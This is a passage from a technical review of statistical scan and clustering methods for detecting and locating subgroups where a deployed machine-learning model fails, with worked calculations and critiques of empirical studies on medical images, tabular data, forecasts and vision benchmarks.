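Suppose the model fails completely in a region, and its error rate there rises from 10% to 100%. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Deciding case by case which of 10,000 cases belong to the region takes a ratio of about √(2 log n) = 4.3, so even a total failure gives too weak a signal. If the region contains 100 cases, the model gets all of them wrong, but it also gets about 990 of the other 9,900 wrong. Only 9% of its errors come from the failing region, and the scores don't distinguish these errors from the rest.

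The formula can also overstate how informative a single case is. With an old error rate of 1%, a total failure has a ratio of nearly 10, yet 9,900 unaffected cases still contain about 99 errors. The conversion works only for totals over enough cases to make the normal approximation reasonable.

Very small regions have the same problem. In 10,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, a run of four errors is more likely than not to occur somewhere by chance. No method can tell such a run from a four-case interval in which the model fails completely. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues, 2015) gives the corresponding example for coin flips, where chance produces runs of length about log₂ n in n flips, or about 13 in a row for 10,000 flips.

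### What randomized ranks lose

The randomized ranks described earlier are valid for right-or-wrong errors, but they discard much of the information. With an old error rate of 10%, a correct prediction gets a random rank between 0 and 0.9, and a wrong one gets a random rank between 0.9 and 1. After conversion to Z-scores, correct predictions average −0.195 and wrong ones average 1.755. If the error rate rises to 20%, the mean is

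0.2 × 1.755 − 0.8 × 0.195 = 0.195,

compared with 0.333 for the standardized errors themselves. Only about a third of the variance of these Z-scores comes from whether the prediction was right. The rest comes from the random tie-breaking.

The required number of cases depends on the square of the ratio, so a region needs (0.333/0.195)² = 2.9 times as many cases to reach the same expected score. The boundary moves from about 100 cases to about 250, slightly less than a 2.9-fold increase, because larger regions have a lower penalty. The factor is larger when errors are rare, reaching about 14 for a small rise from an old error rate of 1%.

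Ranking itself adds little to the signal an audit needs. For normally distributed scores without ties, Arias-Castro and colleagues find that scanning ranks requires a signal only 1.023 times as strong as scanning the scores themselves, or about 5% more cases. They recommend breaking ties at random because the auditor can then calculate the significance threshold once for each sample size. Giving tied cases their average rank requires a new calculation for every dataset. But when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, average ranks take just two values and keep all the information, so the extra computing seems well worth it.

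An auditor can also scan the errors directly, but standardized totals then favour short runs of errors. For a region of k cases with a share p̂ of errors above e₀, a better score is the square root of twice the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\sqrt{2k\left[\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{e_0} + (1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-e_0}\right]}.$$

Kou suggests this score for errors that aren't normal. *Calibrating the scan statistic* cites a proof that the score has at most a 2 exp(−x²/2) chance of exceeding x in a region where nothing has changed, whatever the region's size. The next table shows both kinds of score after subtracting the interval penalty.

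| Region | Standardized total | Likelihood-ratio score |
|---|---|---|
| Four errors in a row, by chance | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 180 affected cases, of which 36 are errors | 1.30 | 0.83 |

The standardized scan would report the chance run, while the likelihood-ratio scan would report the affected region. Setting a minimum region size also helps. Kou's theory for standardized totals requires intervals longer than about (log n)³, which is 780 cases here, but even a much lower minimum would exclude runs of four.

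### Uneven damage and several regions

The Gaussian model gives every affected case the same rise in error, but this matters little for detection. *Calibrating the scan statistic* shows that its guarantee still holds for an uneven rise if the average rise over the interval replaces μ.

Recovery is more sensitive to an uneven rise in errors. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 28% in one half of an interval and from 10% to 12% in the other, so that the average rise is still ten points. With 100 affected cases, the whole interval has an expected score of 3.33 and a penalty of 3.35. The badly affected half has an expected score of 4.24 and a penalty of 3.55, so the scan tends to report that half alone, which gives a recovery error of 0.5. More data don't correct this because, leaving the penalty aside, the whole interval scores higher only if the rise in the milder half is at least 41%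 of the rise in the other. An auditor who wants to fix the worst problem may find this result sufficient, but one who has to notify every affected patient should also check the areas next to the reported region.

Unevenness can make damage easier to detect if the auditor knows the pattern. Oren-Loberman, Jerbi and colleagues (2026), in *Inhomogeneous Submatrix Detection*, study blocks in a table whose cells rise by different amounts, and scan with weights that match the pattern. When no cell's rise is far above the typical one, this scan's performance depends on the sum of the squared rises. In the example above, that sum is 18.2σ², compared with 11.1σ² for an even rise with the same average, so the expected score under ideal weights would be 4.27 instead of 3.33. But auditors seldom know the pattern of a real failure in advance, and Oren-Loberman and colleagues prove results only for detection.

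A scan can report two separate failing regions as one. Suppose a model fails for patients aged 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with equal numbers of patients at every age. The interval from 20 to 34 contains twice as many affected cases as either group and is three times as long, so its expected score is 2/√3, or about 1.15, times as high. Its penalty is also lower. The scan will therefore often report all fifteen years, including the five in the middle where the model is not failing. Ignoring the penalty, merging two equal intervals raises the expected score whenever the gap between them is less than twice the length of either.

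Kou's repeated scan, described earlier, can recover several intervals, but the proof requires the gaps between them to be much longer than log n times the longest interval. For 10,000 cases, log n is about 9. The proof also requires a slightly stronger signal than for a single interval, and the number of intervals must grow no faster than a power of log n. If there are many more, recovery becomes harder than detection, and Kou leaves the best method as an open problem. An auditor who expects two neighbouring failures could instead add unions of two intervals to the region family, which raises its VC dimension from 2 to 4.

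### Cases that are not independent

A deployed model's data often include several visits by the same patient, or many patients treated by the same doctor. Suppose each patient makes five visits, and the errors on any two visits by the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. If a region contains all five visits, the variance of its total is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A 5% test of one fixed region then raises a false alarm 17% of the time. Finding a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 250 visits at the boundary instead of 100.

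*Fast localization of anomalous patches in spatial data under dependence* cites evidence that scans which ignore positive correlation between neighbours produce false clusters and p-values that are too small. But it also proves that when the target is a single interval in a time series, the number of misassigned cases is on the order of σ²/μ², the same as with independent data. For rectangles on a map, nearly the same rate holds if extreme errors are rare enough. Neither result assumes normal noise.

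The theorem's conditions are fairly demanding, however. Correlations must fade with distance, and the region must not touch the edge of the data. The region must also contain many more than √n σ/μ cases, which is 300 for the rise from 10% to 20%, so the theorem doesn't cover regions whose size is near the boundary of 100.

To find several rectangles, the same paper divides the map into blocks and flags those with unusually high averages. It joins neighbouring flagged blocks, discards the small clusters, and locates one rectangle in each remaining cluster. The threshold for flagging uses the *long-run variance*, which is the variance of one case plus all its covariances with other cases. An auditor could estimate it from the calibration period. The guarantee also relies on a normal approximation that mathematicians have not yet proved for maps in general.

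These results cover dependence that fades with distance on the map, but two patients of the same doctor may be far apart in age and still have correlated errors. A simple precaution is to keep each patient's records, or each doctor's, together when shuffling or resampling to compute a region's significance.

### A failure the region family does not contain

If the true region isn't in the family, the scan can at best report a close substitute. The substitute's expected score is ρ times the true region's, where ρ is the overlap fraction from the section on the scan statistic, so the scan needs about 1/ρ² times as many affected cases. When a scan searches only a grid of intervals, a finer grid brings ρ close to 1, but no similar refinement fixes a badly chosen family.

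Suppose the failing region is a circle on a map with evenly spread cases, and the scan searches only upright squares. A square of the same area has ρ = 0.91, so the scan needs only about 21% more cases than if it could search the circle itself. But even the best square has a recovery error of 0.18, however much data the auditor collects.

A missing feature is much worse. If the model fails for patients over 60 with high blood pressure, and half of the patients over 60 have high blood pressure, a scan of age intervals can at best report everyone over 60. Here ρ is 0.71, and the scan needs twice as many affected cases. The group it reports includes one unaffected patient for every affected one, so the recovery error is 1. The result is still useful, because a second scan within that group, this time by blood pressure, could narrow it to the patients with high blood pressure.

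### Too few calibration cases

The signal-to-noise formula treats the old error rate as known, but in practice the auditor estimates it from a calibration set that all the test cases share. Bates and colleagues show that sharing this set makes the p-values dependent, which invalidates Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values into one test. The usual stepwise procedure for controlling the false discovery rate still works because the dependence is positive.

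The effect on a scan depends on where the baseline comes from. If the auditor compares a region's k test cases with a calibration cases from the same region, the comparison is about as informative as

$$\frac{ka}{k+a}$$

test cases with a known baseline. This number is always below a, so labelling more test cases can't make up for a small calibration set. With 100 test cases and 10 calibration cases in the region, it is only 9. Matching 100 cases with a known baseline takes 200 from each period.

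A global baseline uses the whole calibration set, so its error is smaller. The auditor can also avoid that error by comparing the region with the rest of the current test set. *Calibrating the scan statistic* finds that estimating the baseline this way has almost no disadvantage except for the largest regions. But neither baseline can distinguish a new failure from a group that was always difficult, which requires calibration cases from the region itself.

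### What an auditor can change

Extra labels help most when they come from regions already suspected of failing. If the failing group makes up 1% of all cases and labels are sampled at random, the boundary for a rise in its error rate from 10% to 20% is about 100 affected cases, or 10,000 labels in total. For a rise to 15%, it is about 400 affected cases, or 40,000 labels. Given the simulations above, a realistic plan should probably double both totals. Confirming a single suspected region takes far fewer labels. If the old error rate is known, about 70 fresh labels from the region give an 80% chance of detecting the larger rise at the 5% level, and about 250 give the same chance for the smaller one. It therefore makes sense to scan a random sample first and use the remaining labels on the best candidates.

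Searching a smaller family of regions lowers the threshold that the true region's score must exceed. For N separate groups, the highest score expected by chance is about √(2 log N). The table shows the results for a rise from 10% to 20%. They are calculated as if the groups were independent, which overstates the requirement when groups overlap.

| Number of groups searched | Threshold | Affected cases needed |
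|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 54 |
| 1,295 | 3.8 | 129 |
| 923,521 | 5.2 | 247 |

Searching 46,000 times as many groups requires less than five times as many affected cases. Narrowing the family of groups is therefore worthwhile only if the auditor is fairly sure that it still contains the true region or something close to it.

A finer error score can reduce the number of labels needed without restricting the search. Suppose a model predicts the length of hospital stays, and a prediction counts as wrong if its error exceeds a tolerance that 10% of normal errors exceed. If the errors shift on the normal scale until 20% exceed the tolerance, the shift is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 standard deviations. The boundary is then about 63 affected cases for the errors themselves, 100 for right-or-wrong scores, and 250 for randomized ranks of those scores. A classifier's predicted probabilities may offer a similar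 gain if the failure affects them too.

The auditor can also settle for detecting that a failure exists without locating it. This helps most when the affected cases have no simple shape, because the total over all cases can then reveal a failure even if no method can identify which cases are affected (see the previous section). For a compact region, the overall average is a poor detector. It needs about 750 affected cases to detect a rise from 10% to 20% with 80% power, while the penalized scan needs about 180. An auditor with few labels could test for a failure first, as Singh and colleagues do in SHIFT, and use a positive result to justify paying for the labels needed to locate it.

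## What subgroup searches have found in practice

Much recent work on images and text looks for failing groups by *clustering* cases instead of scanning a region family. It groups cases by features that a neural network computes from them, then measures the model's error in each cluster. Clustering needs no recorded attributes such as age or sex, so it is attractive for X-rays and photographs, but the recovery theorems don't cover it. The recidivism audit with Bias Scan, the decision trees for heart attack patients and the main SHIFT studies, all described earlier, used recorded attributes.

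### Clusters of medical images

The X-ray audit described at the start, in which one group had an accuracy of 0.61, grew out of a shorter study. In 2025, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied the same clustering method to X-rays and skin lesion images in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. The method is a simplified version of the program Domino. It uses CLIP, a general model of images and captions, to turn each image into a list of numbers, then combines these numbers with the audited model's predictions and sorts the images into 15 clusters.

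The method fits the clusters on one set of images, then assigns images from a separate test set to those clusters. It never uses the true diagnoses, so the test errors are a fresh check on a fixed list of 15 groups.

The skin-lesion test set had 68,496 images. In one cluster of 738 images, 17 of them malignant, the model's accuracy was 5%. On the X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Groups based on recorded attributes, including lesion colour and size, showed no accuracy gaps this large.

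In the 2026 follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues compared accuracy on each X-ray cluster with accuracy on all the other test images, correcting for the number of comparisons. The difference was significant for 11 of the 15 clusters, compared with 8 of 17 groups based on recorded attributes, so chance is a poor explanation for these gaps.

However, a low accuracy doesn't prove that the model is flawed, because the clustering uses the model's own predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 61% risk of an enlarged heart. It labels all of them positive and is correct for about 610. A method that groups patients with similar predictions will find this group and report an accuracy of 0.61.

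The worst X-ray cluster looks much like this example. The model labelled nearly all of its images positive, but only about 61% showed an enlarged heart. The chance that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one was also lower in this cluster (0.67, compared with 0.86 overall), but this figure tends to fall in any group whose scores are all similar. Comparing predicted with actual risk, as Bias Scan does, would show whether the model overestimates risk in this cluster. The skin-lesion cluster raises the same doubt. It had only 17 malignant lesions, so nearly all of its roughly 700 errors must be false alarms, and the method may just have collected benign lesions that the model called malignant.

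Some clusters with high accuracy look more worrying. In one cluster, associated with men who have a high body mass index, the model was right on 89% of the images but detected only 10% (±10 points) of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% across all images. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

The clusters also depend on the model that produces the features. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the lowest accuracy was again 0.61, but four of the 15 clusters were now associated with lung diseases, compared with none before.

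### An exhaustive search for poor rankings

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) scans all combinations of up to four attribute values, such as married women aged 20 to 29, for groups with an unusually low AUC. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A group's AUC compares only people within that group, so the scan can't detect when the model overestimates everyone's risk there by the same factor.

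They split each dataset into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for groups, testing significance and evaluating the results. The significance test compares each group with 1,000 random sets of cases of the same size and with the same mix of positives and negatives, then corrects for the number of groups tested.

The table compares two versions of the search. The basic version ranks groups by how far their AUC falls below the whole dataset's. The full version multiplies this gap by the size of the group and by a factor that favours an even mix of positives and negatives. It also lowers a group's score if a broader group already scores well. Sizes and gaps are averages over the five groups that each version reported.

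| Dataset (cases) | Basic: size | Basic: AUC gap | Basic: significant | Full: size | Full: AUC gap | Full: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (199,523) | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult (48,842) | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank (45,211) | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit (30,000) | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 | 38 of 100 |
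| Approval (690) | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 | – | – | 0 of 41 |

The basic search's results on real data show why a scan needs a penalty for small regions. The groups it found were barely larger than the minimum of 20 cases, and only one of the 25 groups passed the test on fresh data. In the Census groups, only about 4% of cases were negative, which is one person in a group of 25. If the model happened to rank that person above everyone else, the group's AUC was zero.

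The full search found much larger groups, and many of them passed. Their gaps are modest, and probably still a little too large, because the table seems to give the gaps in the data used for the search. (An average gap of 0.95 could hardly survive in fresh data.)

Multiplying by the number of cases may favour large groups too strongly. The scan statistic Z_R multiplies a region's average score by only the square root of that number. In the Adult data, the groups averaged 6,492 people, more than half of the roughly 12,200 in the search set. The program allows a smaller exponent, which would direct the search to narrower groups.

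Exhaustive search was practical because the program, like SliceLine, calculates an upper limit on the scores of narrower groups and uses it to skip many of those groups. On the Census data, this cut an unweighted search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. With the full weighting for size and class balance, the search was 6.4 times as fast as without the limit. On the smallest dataset, calculating the limits usually took more time than it saved.

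### Error groups in language models

People can often see a possible pattern in a language model's mistakes before they have a list of attributes to search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both mistakes would make sense if the model tended to treat cold places as northern.

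One method helps a person find more cases of a suspected pattern. A small classifier uses a language model's internal features to predict which cases fit the pattern. The person checks the cases where the prediction is least certain, the classifier is updated with those answers, and the process repeats.

One study trained classifiers to identify which online comments in the Jigsaw toxicity dataset belonged to a given group, using features from Llama-3.1-8B. For comments marked with the reaction "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, or 2% of the 12,504 available. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. It needed less tuning and reached 83.0% after 1,000 labels, or about 8%. Groups with typical vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn.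 For some reactions, including "sad", accuracy barely improved over the first 1,000 labels.

These results are about saving labels and don't show that the method can discover a failure. People had defined the groups in advance, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the toxicity classifier makes more errors in them. The accuracies are also hard to judge without the size of each group. If 80% of the comments were outside the "disagree" group, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time.

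A search can produce many descriptions that might explain a language model's errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) presents JANUS, a rule for deciding which ones to report, and calibrates it with decoys. In general, decoys are descriptions that can't explain the errors. If many of them pass the same test as the real descriptions, many of the real ones that pass are probably false too. According to the paper, slice-finding programs can supply the real descriptions, provided that the search and validation stay separate. The medical imaging studies and SubROC meet this condition by splitting their data.

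### When retraining on the region should help

Ali and colleagues went further than these studies by retraining models on the regions their scan found. In their theory, they compare the simple repair described earlier, correcting by the region's average error, with leaving the model alone, which has a total squared error of kμ².

The error after the repair follows roughly from Theorem 1. An affected case that the scan leaves out keeps its error of μ, and an unaffected case that the scan includes gets an unnecessary correction of about μ. Each misassigned case therefore adds about μ² to the squared error. Theorem 1 limits the number of misassigned cases to about D log(n/D), where D = dσ²/μ², so the total is about

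$$\mu^2 \cdot D\log\frac nD = \sigma^2 d\,\log\frac nD.$$

This is the repair bound from the previous section. Theorem 3 proves it up to an unknown constant and an allowance for confidence. The signal strength μ now appears only inside the logarithm. A weaker signal leads to more misassigned cases, but each does less harm.

In the earlier example with n = 10,000, d = 3 and μ/σ = 0.5, the bound is about 20σ² if the constant is 1. Leaving the model alone gives an error of 125σ² when 500 cases are affected, so the repair helps. When 50 are affected, the error is 12.5σ², which is already below the bound, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. In general, the repair starts to help when μ/σ exceeds about √(d log(n/k)/k), the same level at which recovery becomes possible.

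By Theorem 4, any method's average squared error in the hardest region families is at least Tμ²/32, where T is the number of misassigned cases from Theorem 2. With c = 1, this bound is about 0.5σ² in the example. The two bounds depend on the signal, the region family and the sample size in nearly the same way, but they leave a wide range for the actual error.

In their experiments, Ali and colleagues retrained by fitting separate models in the regions or by adding new labelled cases from a region to the training data. Extra cases from outside the failing group harm a flexible model less than a wrong constant correction does. Retraining can therefore improve accuracy even when the reported region is far from the true one, so a gain in accuracy is only weak evidence that the search found the true region.

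### COVID-19 forecasts

In the COVID-19 experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers used recent case numbers, doctor visits and survey reports of symptoms to forecast the share of people with the disease in each US county over 34 weeks. The scan searched circles around each county for the region where the forecasts were worst. The researchers then fitted one model to each of five such regions and another to the whole country, and combined the forecasts in several ways.

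When a region could contain up to a quarter of all counties, averaging the forecasts gave a median relative error of 0.7862, 0.6% lower than the 0.7909 of a single national model. When the cap was a fifth of the counties, the national model did better than all four ways of combining the forecasts. With a cap of a sixth, the best combination's error was only 0.0002 lower than the national model's.

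The scan did better against a simpler method that grouped the counties with the largest individual errors, regardless of location. The scan had the lower error in ten of twelve comparisons, which covered the three caps and four ways of combining forecasts. Searching for compact regions therefore seems to have made the forecasts less sensitive to noise in single counties.

Even the small gain over the national model is doubtful. As Ali and colleagues describe the procedure, they chose the regions in a first pass through the data that used outcomes from the test week. The local models didn't train on those outcomes, but using them to choose the regions gave the local models help that the national model didn't have.

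The maps of the regions look sensible, but a region could include up to 785 counties, enough to contain a whole state without singling it out. In mid-April, when cases rose suddenly in Michigan, the reported region contained all 83 of the state's counties. In late August, it contained Arkansas and Missouri, two of the states worst affected by the Delta variant.

### Poverty maps and product reviews

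In the second experiment, Ali and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate household wealth from satellite images of 19 countries. They tested it on images from the same countries plus Cameroon, Ghana, Malawi and Zimbabwe. The method was a true scan, but it searched over balls in the space of the network's internal features, and these regions are hard to describe in words. The researchers then added new labelled images from the region the scan reported to the training data. For comparison, they instead added the same number of images chosen at random or from near the individual images where the network did worst.

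The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over ten runs, when the region could contain up to 30% of the images.

| Extra training images | All 23 countries | The four new countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2586 | 0.3333 |
| Random | 0.2269 | 0.3231 |
| Near the worst cases | 0.2300 | 0.3261 |
| From the scan's region | 0.2092 | 0.2928 |

Much of the overall improvement came from having more data. Adding random images lowered the error by 0.0317, and choosing them with the scan lowered it by another 0.0177, which is nearly three standard errors, judging by the variation between runs. With smaller regions, the scan's lead over the other methods was less certain. At a cap of 20%, its lead over retraining near the worst cases was about half a standard error.

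In the four new countries, the choice of images mattered more. Random images lowered the error by only 0.0102, while images from the scan's region lowered it by 0.0405. This is the best evidence in the three experiments that the scan found useful images. It also suggests that the region contained many images from those countries, as Ali and colleagues had hoped. They knew which countries were new, so they could have measured the overlap directly, but they don't report it.

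The third experiment predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, including reviews by users who were absent from the training data. With regions of up to 15% of the reviews, retraining on the scan's region raised accuracy from 72.92% to 73.35%. Retraining on random extra reviews raised it to 73.13%, and retraining on reviews near the worst cases raised it to 73.27%. The scan's lead over the worst cases is 0.08 points, less than its standard error over the five runs. For new users, retraining on the scan's region raised accuracy by 0.63 points.

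As described earlier, the scan no longer outperformed the simpler method when the labels were vaguer. Retraining still helped. When the labels contained 1.5 possible ratings on average, adding reviews from the scan's region raised accuracy from 72.64% to 73.14%, the same gain as adding random reviews.

Accuracy inside the reported region rose more, by 1.8 points with full labels. But the scan selected both the extra training data and the region used for this comparison, so Ali and colleagues reasonably treat the result as a sanity check.

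Bissoto and colleagues also retrained the model using one of their X-ray clusters, where accuracy was 0.76 and many images showed pacemakers. They used a method that minimizes the error of the worst group, and defined the groups only by whether an image belonged to the cluster. On images with pacemakers, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is plausible but uncertain, because only 200 test images were labeled for pacemakers, which gives each percentage a standard error of at least about three points.

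### Tests with a known failing group

In the studies above, nobody measured how closely the reported group matched the true one, which was usually unknown. To measure recovery, researchers have to plant a failure or label an existing one by hand.

To test their clustering method, Bissoto and colleagues added two marks to X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, both marks were more common on images of enlarged hearts, so the model could learn to rely on them. In the test data, the marks were equally common on images with and without enlarged hearts. This gave four known groups of images: those with neither mark, only the lines, only the tag, or both.

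The clustering was not given the marks, yet it separated all four groups with only slight mixing. Accuracy in the purest clusters was close to accuracy in the true groups, while an analysis by one mark alone missed the largest gaps. The results don't include a recovery error. With 15 clusters for four groups, a true group was probably spread over several clusters, so a pure cluster could leave out most of its group.

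Siegl and colleagues planted a failure in the Adult data. They chose a group of 54 people at random and reversed the model's ranking of them, which lowered the group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The basic search missed this group. In the full search, the top two groups overlapped heavily with the planted one under each of the three weightings used.

Searches with two other measures of ranking quality failed to find the planted group. None of their ten reported groups had an overlap of 0.1 or more with it, measured as shared cases divided by all cases in either group, so the recovery error was at least 0.9. The test covers only one group and an extreme failure, so it doesn't show how weak a failure SubROC can find. Repeating it with milder changes and groups of different sizes would show this and let an auditor compare SubROC with the theoretical limits.

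Models have known failures on several public image benchmarks. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. Models learn to use the background, so they make more mistakes on water birds on land and land birds on water. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on four such benchmarks.

Their own method works with models that predict human-readable concepts, such as "medium size", before the final answer. It clusters the misclassified images by these predicted concepts. Domino clusters general image features together with the model's errors. Spotlight searches the model's features for dense regions of high error, so it is the closest of the three to a scan.

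The comparison uses *Precision@10*. For each true failing group, this metric takes the ten cases that the method ranks as most typical of the best-matching reported group. The score is the share of those ten cases that belong to the true group.

| Benchmark | Known failing groups | CB-SLICE | Domino | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
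| CelebA | Men with blond hair, women with heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s that are not red, rare pairs of 2s | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Konforti and colleagues think Spotlight did badly because high error alone doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. A scan could have the same problem and merge two failing regions or report only the stronger one.

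Precision@10 is a lenient measure of recovery because it ignores the cases that a method leaves out. A method that reports ten members of a 500-member failing group and nothing else has a Precision@10 of 1 but a recovery error of 0.98. CB-SLICE also clusters only misclassified images. On Waterbirds, its clusters therefore omit the roughly 80% of land birds on water that the model classified correctly, even though those images belong to the group at risk.

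Scores also vary greatly between set-ups. For a standard network on Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 0.53 for Domino, while *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.00. This may be partly because Konforti and colleagues searched images drawn from the training set, where the failing combinations are rare. The theory predicts that smaller failing groups are harder to recover.

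GH-ESD looks for conditions that might cause errors in programs that locate objects in images. A language model proposes the conditions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits the condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. It looks for the steepest such trend among many small sets of objects, so noise can help a false condition pass.

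To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images and the errors of five vision models. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the 21 kinds that concern object detection, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73. The best competing method, which searches through combinations of automatically generated tags, had 0.63. GH-ESD proposed 102 groups, and a language model judged 74% of them to be related to a true failure. The tag search proposed 3,666, of which the language model judged 36% to be related.

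They then used the bicycle condition to retrain an object detector, giving more weight to images that matched it. Average precision for bicycles, which measures how well the detector finds and locates them, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images reached 28.6.

The benchmark is easier than a real audit in one important way, because every error in it belongs to a known failing group. The researchers ensured this by replacing a model's prediction with the correct answer wherever its error matched none of the 42 kinds. In a real audit, most errors may fall outside any failing group, as in the earlier example, where the failing region accounted for only 9% of errors.
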